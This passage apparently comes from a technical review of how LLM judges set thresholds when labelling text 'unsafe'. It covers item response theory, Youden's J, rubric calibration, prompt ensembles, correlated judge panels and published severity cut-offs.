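In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so the estimate of the 50% point came from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. The models responded to whether a tool helped but hardly to how much it helped, and no model said "yes" reliably more often at a help level of 3 than at 1. The 50% point also did not consistently predict how ready a model was to act on other benchmarks. A developer should not assume, then, that a threshold measured on insults also holds for drug recipes.

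### Thresholds without human ratings

Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, can estimate severity and thresholds together from the judge's own scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven judges that rated the quality of summaries, conversations and images. In their model, the probability that item j gets a score of at least k under prompt p is

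P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

The item's quality θ is the same under every prompt, but each prompt has its own steepness α and its own threshold β for each score. If a new wording only makes the judge stricter, the thresholds rise and α stays the same.

Choi and colleagues made small changes to the prompts by introducing typing errors, line breaks and synonyms. Their main measure of consistency is how much the spread of θ among items with the same score varies across prompts, and a judge passes if the variation is below 10%. This measure does not track how far β moved, so it can miss a threshold shift. For example, with two labels, normally distributed quality and no noise, moving the threshold from the average to half a standard deviation above it flips 19% of labels but changes the spread by only about 4%. Developers can detect threshold shifts by comparing the β values directly.

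Detailed instructions often made ratings more consistent. When GPT-4o rated how natural conversations were, detailed instructions reduced the variation from 0.28 to 0.10, and having the model also reason step by step reduced it to 0.01. But adding reasoning to the detailed prompt made GPT-4o mini less consistent on all five criteria.

The method separates differences between items from differences between prompts. Because θ comes from the judge's own scores, the method doesn't remove errors that occur under every prompt, and it can't show whether the threshold is too high by human standards.

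### Choosing a judge

To compare judges, a developer needs labelled examples and a measure that does not depend on what share of those examples is harmful. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F). Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order.

The argument for J comes from how a judge distorts measured rates. If a share x of a model's replies is truly harmful, the judge labels this share harmful:

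y = Hx + F(1 − x)

When two models differ in x, the measured difference is J times the true difference. In the earlier invented example, J is 0.55 when the threshold is 0.75 and 0.49 when it is 1.25. Models with true rates of 10% and 20% get measured rates of 28.2% and 33.6% at the lower threshold, and 15.5% and 20.5% at the higher one. Either threshold ranks the models correctly if it is used for both, but using the lower one for the first model and the higher one for the second would reverse the ranking.

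If the developer knows H and F, they can solve the equation for x to get the true rate. This corrects the total for the judge's strictness but does not show which labels are wrong. It also assumes the error rates are the same for every model under test, which is false if a judge favours replies from its own model family.

J depends on both a judge's discrimination and its threshold. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, 8.3% of 1,000 examples were violations. Judge A caught 76% of them and judge B caught 57%, with false-alarm rates of 14.5% and 7.5%. B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). From these rates, d-prime (discrimination) is 1.76 for A and 1.60 for B, and c (threshold) is 0.18 for A and 0.64 for B. Much of A's advantage in J therefore comes from its lower threshold. Under the equal-spread assumption, if each judge used the threshold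 that maximises its J, A would score 0.62 and B 0.58.

J also gives the two error rates equal weight, which suits comparisons between models but not every moderation service. Accuracy has a similar weakness. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) points out that, for a model that assesses damaged buildings, simply lowering the threshold can raise accuracy on a test with many dangerous buildings.

The choice of model may matter more than the prompt. In the refusal experiment by Gupta and Tanwisuth, the choice of model accounted for 94% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, compared with 29% for the kind of prompt.

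### Fixed rubrics and calibration

A written rubric can specify the threshold that the word "unsafe" leaves open. Alloula and colleagues, for instance, reserved the word for high-severity content. The judge must still interpret the rubric for every text, and its interpretation can vary. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tried to reduce this variation with a system called RULERS.

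RULERS works in three steps. First, a language model turns the rubric into a checklist, which the software reuses unchanged for every text. Next, the judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text, and the software checks that evidence where it can. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 texts with human scores converts the results to the human scale. This calibration corrects a judge that is consistently stricter or more lenient than people.

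When GPT-4o mini judged student essays, its agreement with human scores (1 is perfect) was 0.46 with direct scoring, 0.54 with calibration added and 0.71 with the full system. For summaries, agreement was 0.33, 0.37 and 0.40, and the last two are too close to tell apart. Removing the frozen checklist lowered agreement on essays from 0.71 to 0.68, which could be chance. Agreement stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded or reordered the rubric, but none of their tests concerned safety.

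Freezing the checklist stops the model from interpreting the rubric differently from one text to the next. It doesn't correct mistakes in the rubric or in how the model turned the rubric into a checklist, so the fixed threshold can still be arbitrary. Calibration corrects for a judge that is consistently too strict, but a developer must repeat it after changing the prompt or the judge, and it can't restore distinctions the judge failed to make.

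Detailed prompts with examples can also bring a judge closer to human standards. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences that 15 people had each rated from 1 to 7. The average gap between a judge's mean rating and the human mean was 0.21 points with a minimal prompt and 0.12 with a long one. The format of the scale mattered too. When it ran from −3 to 3, judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because zero suggests a neutral text rather than a moderately toxic one.

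In the same study, judges compared answers to hard exam questions with the correct answers. Detailed prompts rarely changed the judges' accuracy, but they lowered the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, or about 21 errors in 600 answers, so the drop amounts to about six answers.

Results also vary with the choice of examples in the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that accuracy on questions about videos ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% depending on which single labelled example the prompt contained.

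Developers who have access to a model's internals can move its threshold directly. Dong and colleagues did this by adding a fixed pattern to models' internal activity. In a test of when to call a tool, this lowered Mistral-24B's threshold (c) from 0.39 to −0.13 and raised its rate of calls from 37% to 55%, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Across their tests, lowering the threshold helped models that had been too cautious and harmed those that had been too quick to act, so a developer has to measure the threshold before moving it.

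### What averaging removes

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes reducing noise by having a judge score each answer eight times and averaging the scores. In the earlier invented example, noise gave an item just below the threshold a 40% chance of being labelled "unsafe". Averaging eight scores reduces that chance to 24%. Two such averages would still give the item different labels 36% of the time, compared with 48% for two single scores, so averaging does not make the labels of borderline items stable.

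Repeating a prompt does not remove the effect of its wording. Yagubyan gave two judges ten questions under two equivalent prompts, 20 times each. The majority choice was the same under both prompts on eight questions for one judge and seven for the other.

A prompt ensemble averages over several wordings instead. Suppose that each score contains a bias shared by all wordings, an error specific to the wording with standard deviation σ_w, and random noise with standard deviation σ_e. If the judge scores an item m times under each of k wordings, the variance of the average is

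σ_w² / k + σ_e² / (km)

This formula omits the shared bias because averaging does not change it. For the same number of calls, varying the wording reduces the standard deviation much more than repeating one prompt. With σ_w at 0.3 and σ_e at 0.2, running one prompt twelve times leaves a standard deviation of 0.31, while running twelve differently worded prompts once each leaves 0.10.

### Panels of several judges

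Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested repetition and panels on safety comparisons. Repeating a comparison changed at most 5.7% of a judge's votes. Most of these changes cancelled out, so how often the judge preferred one model's answers over another's changed by at most 0.6 points. Newer judges are not clearly steadier, since repetition flipped up to 6.8% of their verdicts in the experiment with reworded safety policies.

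Their best panel took the majority vote of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose these models partly because Sonnet favoured the second answer and Llama the first, so the two biases would tend to cancel. Panels agreed with people about as well as the best single judges, and this one was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most individual judges.

Some sensitivity remained, especially to apologies. The researchers put an apology and a refusal before an otherwise unchanged answer, then asked the models which version was safer. Llama favoured the apologetic version by a net 66 points and Sonnet by 46. Because two of the three voting models shared this preference, a majority vote couldn't remove it.

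Later studies of other tasks agree that judges share many errors. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 between judges, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that averaging five judges' scores brought them closer to human ratings, but that averaging more judges moves the result toward the judges' common view,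 even where it differs from people's.

Using a panel of judges also doesn't remove the average strictness of its members. On a general test of chat quality, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributed more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores to constant differences between judges. Calibration can remove such differences before the vote.

### Scores with a published cut-off

Researchers can also publish a severity score together with the level at which the label "harmful" starts to apply, but this cut-off differs between papers. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) counts any severity above 0 as harmful. *MHSafeEval* (2026), on mental-health counselling, starts at severity 2, and human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used level 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The levels also mean different things, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

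A published score lets readers apply their own cut-off and see how close a text is to it. It also gives more information about discrimination. As Cacioli notes for confidence ratings, each level acts as a separate threshold, so a five-point score yields four pairs of hit and false-alarm rates instead of one.

A published cut-off can still be wrong. In *MHSafeEval*, the labels matched those of two experts in 77.9% to 86.8% of cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Even with a fixed cut-off, the scores can still drift when the prompt changes.

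### Reading a single "unsafe"

Someone who receives an unexplained "unsafe" label should first find out what the word meant in the judge's instructions. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) collected published judge prompts and found that some require only harmful content, while others also require specific details that answer the request. A vague but hateful reply could be labelled unsafe under one prompt and safe under another.

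If the judge is still available, the user can repeat the question in several wordings. A label that changes suggests a borderline text or a noisy judge. The user can also ask for a severity score and the cut-off, although the judge may give a score that merely fits its label. Disagreement from other judges is another warning sign, and it also predicts which verdicts flip under pushback.

A user can locate the threshold most directly by submitting milder and more severe versions of the same text. For a reply about lock-picking, the user could remove the exact movements, then the name of the tool, until only the type of lock remains. If the label changes when the movements are removed, the threshold lies between the versions with and without them. If even the last version is labelled "unsafe", either the threshold is very low or the label depends on the subject rather than the amount of help.

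When none of this is possible, the label's value depends on the judge's error rates and on how common harm is. Of Collot and colleagues' 1,000 examples, 8.3% were violations. Among the examples that judge A flagged, the share was 32%. It was 41% for judge B, which sounds stricter but is less easily triggered. By the earlier formula, a 32% chance of a violation justifies blocking the text only if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

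If the user doesn't know these rates either, the label shows only that one judge, following one set of instructions, placed the text above an unknown threshold. That may be a good reason for a person to read the text, but it doesn't show how harmful the text is.
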